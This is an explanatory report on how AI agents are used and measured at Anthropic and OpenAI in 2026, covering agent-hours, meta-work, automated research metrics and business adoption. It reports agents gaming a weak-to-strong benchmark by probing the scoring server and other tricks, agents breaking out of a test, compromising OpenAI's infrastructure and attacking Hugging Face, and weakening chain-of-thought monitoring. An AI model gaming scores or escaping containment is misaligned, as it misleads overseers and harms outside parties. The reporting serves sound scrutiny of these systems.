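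The median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, and technical staff who manage no people spend 16% more. Hochstein quotes the study's remark that a break from managing agents usually means joining a meeting. Some of the time agents spend waiting is therefore useful, because colleagues are using it to decide what the agents should do next.

The 80% figure also affects how to read the six-to-one ratio. The count of agent-hours excludes only waits longer than 30 minutes, so it may include shorter ones. At the extreme, if 80% of the six hours were waiting, agents would have worked for 1.2 hours per employee hour. If all six hours were work, and that work was the other 20% of session time, sessions were open for 30 hours per employee hour. Over a 40-hour week, that is 1,200 hours, or about seven sessions per employee running day and night. Fewer sessions would be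 needed if subagents were counted separately.

The reading figures allow a rough check of the agent-hours. At 19 agent-hours per employee hour, an employee in research has 760 agent-hours in a 40-hour week. Spread over that time, 8.5 million tokens is about three tokens a second. At the company-wide ratio of six to one, it is about ten tokens a second. Models usually write dozens of tokens a second, so unless the token count leaves out subagents, agents were writing for only a fraction of the hours counted and spent the rest running tools, reading or waiting.

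### Whether it matters that agents are idle

Hochstein, an engineer who writes about failures in software systems, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. This is a good objection, because an idle agent generally costs nothing, whereas an idle factory machine ties up money and an idle employee draws a salary. Users generally pay for the tokens that a model reads and writes, and a waiting agent is a saved conversation that uses none. Resuming after a long break can cost somewhat more, because the provider may have to process the conversation again.

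The waiting share can also rise without any loss of output. Suppose each time an agent stops, a person needs three minutes to read its message and reply, and the agent then works for six minutes. One person can keep three agents going, because the first finishes just as the person has answered the other two. Each agent waits for three minutes out of every nine, or a third of the time.

Now suppose the same person opens ten sessions. Replying to all of them takes 30 minutes, during which each agent works for six minutes and waits for 24, or 80% of the time. The person still sends 20 replies an hour, and on average two agents are still working at any moment, so the seven extra agents add only waiting. An employee who keeps a session open for every idea will therefore have a high waiting share whether or not the day is busy.

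In this example the person is the bottleneck, but the 80% figure doesn't measure how much they limit output. That depends on how long an agent works for each minute of attention it gets, which here is two minutes. To reach six agent-hours per employee hour with the same three-minute replies, each agent would have to work for 18 minutes between replies, even if employees did nothing but answer agents. Unless the company hires more people or makes the work easier to check, it can raise output only by letting agents run for longer or by checking them faster, and both leave less human attention for each piece of work.

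Claude Code was already running for longer without human input before the 2026 study. Anthropic's 2025 survey found that it completed around 20 actions before needing input, up from about 10 six months earlier. Yet more than half of the employees surveyed said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work, and they still expected to check most of what the agent did.

Eliminating waiting would not remove the bottleneck. If waiting fell from 80% of session time to zero, agents would work up to five times as long, and the time an engineer would need for reading would rise from 424 hours a week to as much as 2,120.

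Better evidence that people limit output comes from outside Anthropic. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, economists Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made coding more productive, but firms' software output rose by less than that gain would suggest. They trace the shortfall to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes.

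This supports the claim that human attention is the bottleneck and shows where the work piles up. Anthropic's quality checks compared code already in the project's record and found agents' code no worse. Chen and Stratton studied the process before code entered the record and found that changes needed more correction. Both findings can be true if reviewers are catching the extra faults. In that case, the good results depend on the reviewing that companies are trying to reduce.

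Agents also wait for things other than people. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features for an iPhone app. A lead agent approved each plan, arranged two AI reviews and merged the result, so the agents did not have to wait for a person's approval. Even so, the model was working for only 26% of the 14.6 hours. The rest went to tasks such as running tests, building the app and trying it in a simulated phone. After a few changes to the set-up, the next run produced twice as many features. This was one developer's project, with one agent building at a time, but it suggests that a company that removed people from the process entirely would soon meet another bottleneck, though perhaps one that is easier to fix.

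Waiting may mainly burden the people who use agents. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes interviews with 12 people who used agents every day. Their agents often ran for several minutes. Watching felt like wasted time, but people who switched to something else lost track of what the agent had been doing and found it hard to pick up again.

Agents also use human attention poorly. An Anthropic engineer compared them to children who ask for a juice box to be opened as urgently as they would ask for help with a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this with cognitive systems engineering, a field that has studied how people work with automation since the early 1980s. A central idea of the field is that automation changes people's work rather than just reducing it. More than twenty years ago, Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues argued that a machine can be a good team member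 only if it can work out what the people around it are doing and intend to do. An agent that cannot do this cannot judge whether its question is worth an interruption.

### Meta-work

Anthropic's employees have responded by spending more effort managing their agents. The study calls this meta-work, which includes writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning and reviewing the work of other agents, building dashboards to monitor them and documenting how to work with them. Meta-work rose from 10% of employees' interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The share was highest, at 29%, among staff who run the company's infrastructure.

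These figures come from an AI classifier that read a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries and judged whether each described meta-work. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise, since the margin of error would be about two or three percentage points if half of the sample came from each period. But a one-line summary gives the classifier little information. For example, "Review the test results" could mean checking another agent's work or simply doing the job.

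The 22% is a share of sessions, but some accounts present it as a share of time. Bot Mutiny, for example, reports that employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents. The share of working time could be higher or lower. An engineer who reads an agent's code for an hour without opening a new chat does an hour of management that the classifier doesn't count. On the other hand, a session spent building a dashboard may take ten minutes of the employee's time and an hour of the agent's.

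The staff survey of April 2026 gives some further support. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) reports that 20% of the answers to an open question about how AI had changed people's daily work described a shift from doing the work to "managing Claudes". This does not necessarily mean 20% of the staff.

Most meta-work is people managing agents, but some of it sets up agents to manage other agents. Employees have built an agent that sorts other agents' requests by urgency, and loops in which one agent reviews another's output. They have also tried giving agents performance reviews. The sorting agent addresses the juice box problem but creates a new risk. If it ranks a serious question last, the agent that asked may be left waiting while its user, seeing a short queue, has no reason to suspect a problem. The study measures how much meta-work employees do, so it cannot show how well these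 arrangements work.

Hiring has changed along with management. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. The company still hired more technical staff overall, but about a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said AI had led them to hire less. Managers now put more weight on judgement and the ability to work independently. In effect, agents have taken over the well-defined tasks that companies used to give to juniors, and Anthropic wants people who can decide what those tasks should be. Hochstein finds this unsurprising and depressing, because an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of seniors. It would then also lack people qualified to supervise agents.

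### Reviewing finished work instead of steering

OpenAI has tried to save human attention with Symphony, a system released in spring 2026. When a person adds a job to a task board, the kind of shared list software teams already use to track work, Symphony starts an agent to do it. The person reviews the finished result instead of steering the agent while it works.

In the earlier example, this amounts to making the six minutes of work much longer. The person no longer has to keep ten half-finished conversations in mind, and an agent that runs until it has something to show needs less attention along the way. The drawback is that nobody corrects a misunderstanding early, as with the subagents in Anthropic's research system, so the reviewer has to notice when a well-made answer addresses the wrong question.

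OpenAI reported that merged pull requests on some of its teams rose by 500% in the first three weeks. This is a before-and-after count, so it doesn't show how much of the rise came from Symphony rather than from better models or a team's enthusiasm for a new tool. It also has the same weakness as Anthropic's count of commits, because people will start more agents for small jobs and experiments when starting one takes only a line on a task board.

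A merged pull request is a slightly better measure than a commit, because someone or something had to accept it. But six times as many pull requests require six times as many reviews, and Chen and Stratton found the delay in review. Unless OpenAI's reviewers had a lot of spare time, each pull request now gets less of their time. A model already reads every internal pull request at OpenAI, so AI reviewers may be doing some of the work people used to do.

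In a smaller experiment with 16 people, *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* also tested a way to keep the person involved during the run. Sidecar, an AI assistant, reads an agent's record while the agent is working and points out decisions it has made without asking. It helped participants stay focused on their task and notice where their own instructions had been too vague. Vague instructions are easy to correct in the first few minutes, but under Symphony they would be found only at the review, if the reviewer noticed them. However, Sidecar's users depend on a second model to choose which decisions to show them, and they will probably overlook the ones it leaves out.

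## AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic: how much direction agents have taken over

Someone who hands a job to OpenAI's Symphony and reviews the result still decides what the job is. Such decisions are a large part of research, where people choose a problem, pick the next idea to try and judge when to drop one. OpenAI and Anthropic want agents to take over some of these choices because they hope AI will help develop the next generation of AI. Both companies have published figures on their progress, which are good evidence that agents carry out much of the research but weaker evidence that agents can direct it.

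OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. This meant a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take an expert several days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published that month, reports that the company met the goal by its own measurements. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as a system that could set its own research questions, so the main difference between the intern and the researcher is who directs the research.

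### Agent time at OpenAI

By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time was less than the time people worked. Kahn describes the figure as three days of research output for each human day, but OpenAI measured running time rather than output.

Agents' running time kept rising, reaching an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is about 46 hours, or almost two agents running day and night for each researcher. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents at once. In the September figures, OpenAI included subagents in these peaks as well as agents that people had started themselves, so a researcher with four agents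 running may have instructed only one.

Anthropic's research organisation had 19 agent-hours per employee-hour in August, six times OpenAI's ratio that month. The companies may count running time differently, and OpenAI calls anyone in its research organisation a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The gap is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic has handed more of the direction of its research to agents than OpenAI has.

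OpenAI also valued its researchers' agent use at the prices an outside customer would pay. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 a day and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. By October, these figures were $2,400 and $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). At $2,400 a day, a researcher would use $576,000 over 240 working days. Some of the rise reflects a switch to more expensive models, and OpenAI's real costs are presumably lower than its list prices.

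OpenAI asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. The headcount answer means they valued six people with agents about as much as ten without. If a team's output is proportional to its size, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's employees estimated for themselves, though the prospect of losing colleagues may have affected how OpenAI's respondents answered.

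### What researchers hand over

OpenAI sorted the tokens the agents wrote by type of work. It used a classification from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them.

In January 2026, most of the tokens were used for research and infrastructure code. By August, every type of work had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal share.

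Technical help from AI has replaced some work between colleagues. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours where researchers could bring experiments that wouldn't run, but attendance has fallen and one team has stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal support channels have also fallen. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes an employee who regrets the same change there and calls each favour Claude does instead of a colleague "a lost bid for human collaboration".

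OpenAI states that people set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. That may well be true, but the small share of tokens that agents spend on planning is weak evidence for it. A decision to abandon one line of research for another may take a paragraph, while the code for the new experiments takes thousands of lines. Even if agents made every important decision at OpenAI, planning would probably account for few of their tokens.

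According to The Rundown AI, researchers interviewed for OpenAI's November report credited humans with the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra that came up in the interviews. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. They also complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". Still, one researcher had "no confidence" that humans would keep their advantage in ideas.

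### How an AI classifier judged success

OpenAI has too many agent sessions for people to grade, so for the September report it used an agent as a classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person and recorded whether anyone had intervened. It excluded tasks if it could find no evidence of the real outcome or if the classifier was uncertain.

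Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group during the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. The four to eight hours are an estimate of how long a person would take. Kahn treats them as the agents' working time, which might be twenty minutes or two days.

The November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), concentrated on tasks that agents finished without any intervention. EconoTimes gives the main results:

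| Task | Period | Completed without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | March | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work | October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October | 79% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | August to mid-October | 25% |

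The summary of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) treats the 25% figure for serving code as a 75% failure rate, but some of the remaining tasks may have succeeded after a person helped.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. This could change the overall success rate a lot, because success differs so much between kinds of work. For example, if researchers delegated only monitoring and serving code, with the success rates in the table, agents would complete 36% of tasks unaided when monitoring made up a fifth of them. They would complete 52% when it made up half, without having improved at anything. Such a rise would occur if researchers learned what agents are good at and gave them more of that work.

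OpenAI excluded uncertain cases for the September report, which also affects the success rate. If a classifier finds 40 clear successes, 30 clear failures and 30 uncertain cases, the published success rate is 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. It is probably at the lower end, since the uncertain cases are likely to include many subtle failures. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison and may have treated uncertain cases differently.

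Missed errors are harder to deal with. If a researcher accepts an analysis containing an agent's subtle mistake, the record looks like a success, and a similar model may also miss the mistake. A rise in work completed without intervention can also mean that people are checking less. A researcher might catch and correct an agent's mistake when supervising only that agent, but miss it when supervising six.

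The 79% success rate for monitoring training runs needs particular care because monitoring is a kind of supervision that agents have taken over. Most checks on a training run probably find nothing wrong. If one check in five should raise an alarm, an agent that never raised one would be right 80% of the time. Anyone relying on these agents would need to know how many of the real problems they caught and how many false alarms they raised, which the success rate doesn't show.

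Anthropic similarly has a Claude model read sessions of Claude Code and count one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting after another, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same work would have taken a person two to three days.

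In that case, the engineer chose the problem and Claude chose the method. Anthropic has since estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, The Rundown AI reports. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate therefore measures how few instructions Claude needs, and a task can count as led by Claude even if a person decided it was worth doing. The estimate weights tasks by the time people spend on them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

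### Nine agents on a safety problem

In an Anthropic experiment in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 work on an open problem in AI safety without telling them which experiments to run (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*).

The problem was how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. It stands in for a problem people may face, that of supervising AI smarter than they are. The weak model labels training examples, some of them wrongly, and the strong model learns from those labels. If the strong model learns to copy the mistakes, it ends up no better than the weak one. The researchers wanted a training method that would let the strong model use what it already knows to overcome the errors.

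They scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved. The floor is the weak model's own score. The ceiling is the score that the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. The share of the gap recovered is

(strong model's score after weak teaching − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would recover half of the gap.

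The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies was better. Both models were small, open Qwen models, so that each training run took less than two hours. Each agent worked in its own sandbox and sent its predictions to a server, which returned a score. No agent led the others, but they shared results on a forum and could copy one another's code.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best method recovered 23% of the gap. The agents then recovered 97% in five days. They worked 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 an hour.

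In the invented example, the people would have raised the strong model's score from 60% to 64.6%, and the agents would have raised it to 79.4%. But the people tuned existing methods and did not try to invent new ones. Even if the two people had worked ten hours a day, they would have spent 140 hours in total, less than a fifth of the agents' time. The agents also started with the people's code. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that agents have better ideas than researchers would have had in the same time. Still, the agents found ideas that worked on this task for $18,000, which may matter more to a company with more research questions than researchers.

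One of the unusual methods used the strong model's internal grouping of the training examples to check whether the weak model's label for each example fitted with the labels of its neighbours. It also checked a few other signs of quality, then kept the best half of the examples and trained only on those. The method recovered 75% of the gap, and Wen and colleagues describe it as alien. They had expected many of the directions that succeeded to fail.

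### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In a further test on mathematics questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. On programming questions, where the model had to predict whether code worked, agents ran the code instead. They also worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models tended to be right.

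Agents also exploited the scoring server. They submitted the same predictions twice with one answer changed, and the better score revealed the correct answer. They did this for the five examples they were least sure of. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model with different random settings, kept the one that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation.

Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the tests difficult to cheat on, but none of them predicted these tricks. When they patched the set-up, the agents found new ones. The researchers' decision to allow unlimited submissions made the problem worse, but a limit helped only when it was as strict as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With a looser limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

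Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries. They may have missed some. Because agents could keep adjusting their methods to the test, the 97% figure is likely somewhat too high even without deliberate cheating.

The methods' results on tasks the agents had not developed them for are a better guide. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming, and the programming figure was still twice what the human-developed methods achieved. Another method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the programming results worse, because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were poor for code.

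The researchers then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. The method improved the result by half a percentage point, which could have been due to chance. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical report shows that it recovered 78% of the gap on the small models, while at least one other method recovered 93%. Wen and colleagues suspect they had not drawn out the large model's knowledge well enough and that a better attempt might work. But they also think agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given. A company that adopted an agent's method because of its score alone could easily be disappointed.

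### What people still decided

People chose the problem, the models, the data and the score. They also disqualified entries and picked which methods to test further. Anthropic says people's only meaningful role was setting the direction, which seems to undervalue the disqualifications. Without them, a method that recovered the gap by looking up answers could have counted as a success.

The researchers directed the agents with nine short suggestions, which took very little effort and raised the share of the gap the agents recovered by nearly 30 percentage points. Each suggestion gave one agent a different and deliberately vague place to start, such as using tools for studying a model's internals or considering whether to give some training examples more weight. Without the suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under 69% of the gap, which was still almost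 three times as much as people had recovered.

Agents did worse when the researchers directed them in more detail, for example by making them follow a fixed sequence of proposing ideas, planning, coding and testing. In early trials, the researchers also had Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance, which worked much worse than vague suggestions from people. The ideas clustered around a few approaches, and many that sounded sensible turned out to be useless. A lead agent that planned the whole project at the start might well have made the same mistake.

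Few problems are like this one, where a computer can score an answer without anyone having to understand it. In another example, Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Agents can try far more ideas than a person has time for when they have a fixed goal and a reliable score, but most safety research has neither. Anthropic tried to get closer to such research in a follow-up, where Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks of common failures such as deception and flattery, but this work still relied on scores that people had chosen.

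### The test of 129 detours

Most research decisions are smaller than choosing a problem. For example, a researcher who gets an odd result has to decide whether to repeat the experiment, look at the data or try something else. Anthropic used real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 to test whether Claude could make such decisions.

The test used 129 moments selected because the researcher's next step had led the session off course before it got back on track. Various Claude models were shown the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the AI or the researcher had suggested the better step. The suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, were judged better 51% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

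This does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. Even an ordinary suggestion had a good chance of beating the researcher's choice. Similarly, a decent amateur chess player shown only the positions where a grandmaster blundered would often find a better move, but would still lose a game to the grandmaster.

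Anthropic says as much, and ran a check that gets far less attention. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The two results allow a rough calculation. If a share *p* of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong, Claude's suggestion wins in

0.64 × *p* + 0.20 × (1 − *p*)

of cases. For this to reach one half, *p* would have to be 68%. Claude would come out ahead only if researchers went wrong in more than two thirds of their decisions. Many decisions are neither detours nor strong moves, so the real break-even point could be different, but the calculation gives some idea of how much the 64% depends on the selection.

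The judge is another source of doubt. It compared a choice that was known to have failed with a suggestion from Claude that nobody had tried, so any flaws in the suggestion had not had a chance to show. The judge was also a Claude model, and might rate ideas like its own more highly. The check on strong moves rules out a judge that always favours Claude, but not one that favours it in close cases.

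The change from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models were tested on the same selected moments and scored by the same kind of judge. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about eight or nine percentage points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Anthropic regards it as an early signal, which seems about right. In practice, an agent could comment on a researcher's next step and leave the decision to the researcher, since it might catch some detours but would also object to many good ideas.

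### How much faster the research goes

If people keep the direction and agents do the rest, people's share of the work limits how fast research can go. Anthropic refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about programs in which only some parts can run faster. Applied to research, if *d* is the share of the original work that only people can do, and agents do the rest *s* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*d* + (1 − *d*) ÷ *s*)

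If people still do a tenth of the work and agents do the rest ten times as fast, research goes 5.3 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would make it only ten times as fast. Anthropic estimates that setting direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the work, which would allow more than a tenfold gain. But *d*, the share left to people, also includes checking. The formula treats *d* as constant, although people have more to check when agents produce more results. Anthropic already reports that employees have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue.

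METR tried to measure the actual effect at Anthropic and found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI. METR thinks help from AI probably explains most of this increase. But METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR considered most informative. The estimate also leaves out research with unclear goals, where people's judgement matters most. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

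### The July 2026 pause

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that provides isolated computing environments for training, and restored it with much tighter restrictions. Its agents had also broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After that attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the latest models it intended to release.

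This pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them for weaknesses and extend its monitoring of agents. Some other work resumed under stricter controls, and some remained on hold. Between 20 July and 6 August, OpenAI used most of its reinforcement learning compute for Astra-class models, its most capable, to test the new safeguards. People could therefore still stop the agents' work, at least on the models that worried them most, although they did so only after the agents had done the damage.

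OpenAI reports that on 7 August it restricted Astra to more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. For other models it rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that the other models were already using nearly three times as much computing power as the Astra class, so total use fell by only about 2%. Researchers had switched the chips to other work. OpenAI concludes that debates about slowing AI down should also cover what happens to the computing power a restriction frees.

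Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the restriction. If OpenAI wanted to contain a model with dangerous abilities, it did not matter that other models got more training. If a government wanted to slow AI research overall, a rule covering only the most capable model would achieve much less than it seemed to. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, about a month after the restriction.

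OpenAI's count of workweeks contributed to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. EconoTimes reports that the company attributed the rise to new hires, staff transfers and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident.

### Pachocki's warning and the case for automated safety research

On the same day as its September report, OpenAI published *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki expects AI systems to drive more and more of their own development over the next few years, and worries that nobody is prepared for the consequences. He believes no laboratory has solved alignment (getting AI to act as people want) and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share minimum safety standards,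 and wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce those standards.

His most specific concern is about monitoring. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish a model for what it writes there, so that the model has no incentive to hide bad intentions. People and AI monitors, such as OpenAI's own, can then read the reasoning for signs of trouble.

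According to Pachocki, OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring its models' reasoning. The company wants to keep that reasoning separate from the text it supervises, but agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, and it has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and can do more without writing any. He thinks better techniques may help, including monitoring the network's internals, but he expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

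OpenAI nevertheless wants to automate research, partly for safety. It argues that an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment, secure important infrastructure and help defend against dangerous agents. Pachocki adds that safety has usually advanced along with AI in general. Reading a model's chain of thought, for example, became possible only once companies had built models that reason in words. He thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI.

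Kahn objects that this is circular, since the remedy for powerful AI is more powerful AI. Pachocki's answer is that companies should use automated research to improve safety as they go, and build a more capable system only when they have good evidence that it is safe. This avoids the circularity, but it works only if people can tell whether the agents' safety research is good.

The April experiment gives some reason to doubt that safety research will keep pace with capabilities research. The agents made rapid progress on a safety problem with a clear score, and gamed the score in ways nobody had foreseen. Anthropic concedes that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that alignment research, unlike capabilities research, often has no such score. Pachocki observes that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others. If so, automation may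 well speed up capabilities research more than safety research, which would widen the gap he worries about. OpenAI accepts that it can't assume safety will keep pace.

Competition is also a problem. Pachocki does not think greatly accelerating this research is the right collective choice, especially in the short term, but he directs OpenAI towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Other companies can reason the same way, which is presumably why he wants standards that bind every company.

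People can still follow the agents' methods. Wen and colleagues needed far less time to understand and verify these methods than they would have needed to invent them. They expect the methods to become harder to follow if companies reward agents only for results, and suggest training agents to produce ideas that people can understand.

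## Adoption and measured productivity outside the AI laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI are unusual employers because their staff build agents and can use new models before anyone else. Most American businesses do not use AI, let alone agents that manage other agents.

The U.S. Census Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of them used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. TechInformed, citing a government working paper, gives just over 21% for the second quarter. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) puts the latest Census figure at a quarter of businesses, and at more than 60% of computing and publishing firms.

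Firm adoption rates count small and large firms equally unless they are weighted by size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment. Workers report more use than firms do. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the 18% with a survey in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. Some of these individuals presumably use chatbots that their employers have not officially adopted.

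The main source on agents in particular is a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that 40% of respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue are scaling up agents, meaning they have moved beyond experiments and pilots, compared with 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Agents are much rarer in any single part of a business. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* cites 12% of respondents scaling agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

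McKinsey's survey is better evidence about large companies interested in AI than about business in general. Nearly nine in ten of its 1,719 respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, several times the Census rate, and more than a third worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

None of these surveys counts agents that direct or check other agents, and no representative survey appears to do so. McKinsey's definition of scaling up agents, for example, covers both a company with one agent answering customers' emails and a company with a lead agent and fifty subagents.

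Vendors publish more favourable numbers. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* found that 57% of organisations used agents for multi-stage work and 16% for processes spanning several teams. Anthropic also reports that 80% saw a measurable return on their investment, based on responses from more than 500 technical leaders. In McKinsey's survey, only 37% of respondents credited AI with any effect on operating profit, about the same as the year before. Both figures could be right, since a project can pay for itself without noticeably changing a company's profit. But the 80% figure could also be inflated, because technical leaders may well have chosen the projects they were judging and Anthropic sells agents.

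Forecasts should be discounted more heavily. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's survey respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In 2026, 14% reported that it had, and 39% expected it to do so in the year ahead. These forecasts came mostly from customers predicting changes in their own organisations. A vendor predicting its customers' behaviour knows less about them and has more to gain from a high forecast.

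### Where agents do most of their work

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's programming interface. Customer service, sales, finance and online shopping each made up a few percent at most.

The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, is somewhat overstated, since about half of the calls came from outside software engineering. The sample also favours software. A coding agent may edit and test a file dozens of times in one job, while an agent that answers a customer may need two calls, so software's share of all the agents in use is probably lower than its share of calls. The study also covers only one provider, whose models are popular with programmers.

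Other fields may adopt agents more slowly than software has. Anthropic suggests that people in law, medicine and finance may take longer to trust agents because the output is harder to check. Companies in those fields would then have more reason to want an AI reviewer, but they would also find it harder to judge how well the reviewer works.

People were less involved in the harder work. A person appeared to play some part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on the most complex. These figures are upper limits, because the Claude model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The data also do not show how often another AI had taken the person's place. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests into one session, so it cannot tell whether a customer's agent is working alone, directing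 other agents or taking instructions from one.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes true multi-agent systems as still in their infancy. Agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, as a lead agent does with a subagent, but they have trouble working together as long-lived equals with their own goals.

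### How Anthropic's customers have reorganised

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) gives more detail about individual companies, drawing on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. The researchers chose the companies for variety, from AI start-ups to law firms, trucking companies and century-old businesses (Faisal, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, 2026), so the study's percentages can't be applied to the whole economy.

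Much of the AI use was quite modest. Staff had built their own software with coding agents. Of the about 100 examples the researchers could classify, 80% automated something people had done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets or chasing documents, and the rest replaced existing software. In these examples people used agents to build tools, and Faisal's account includes no company where one agent directs others.

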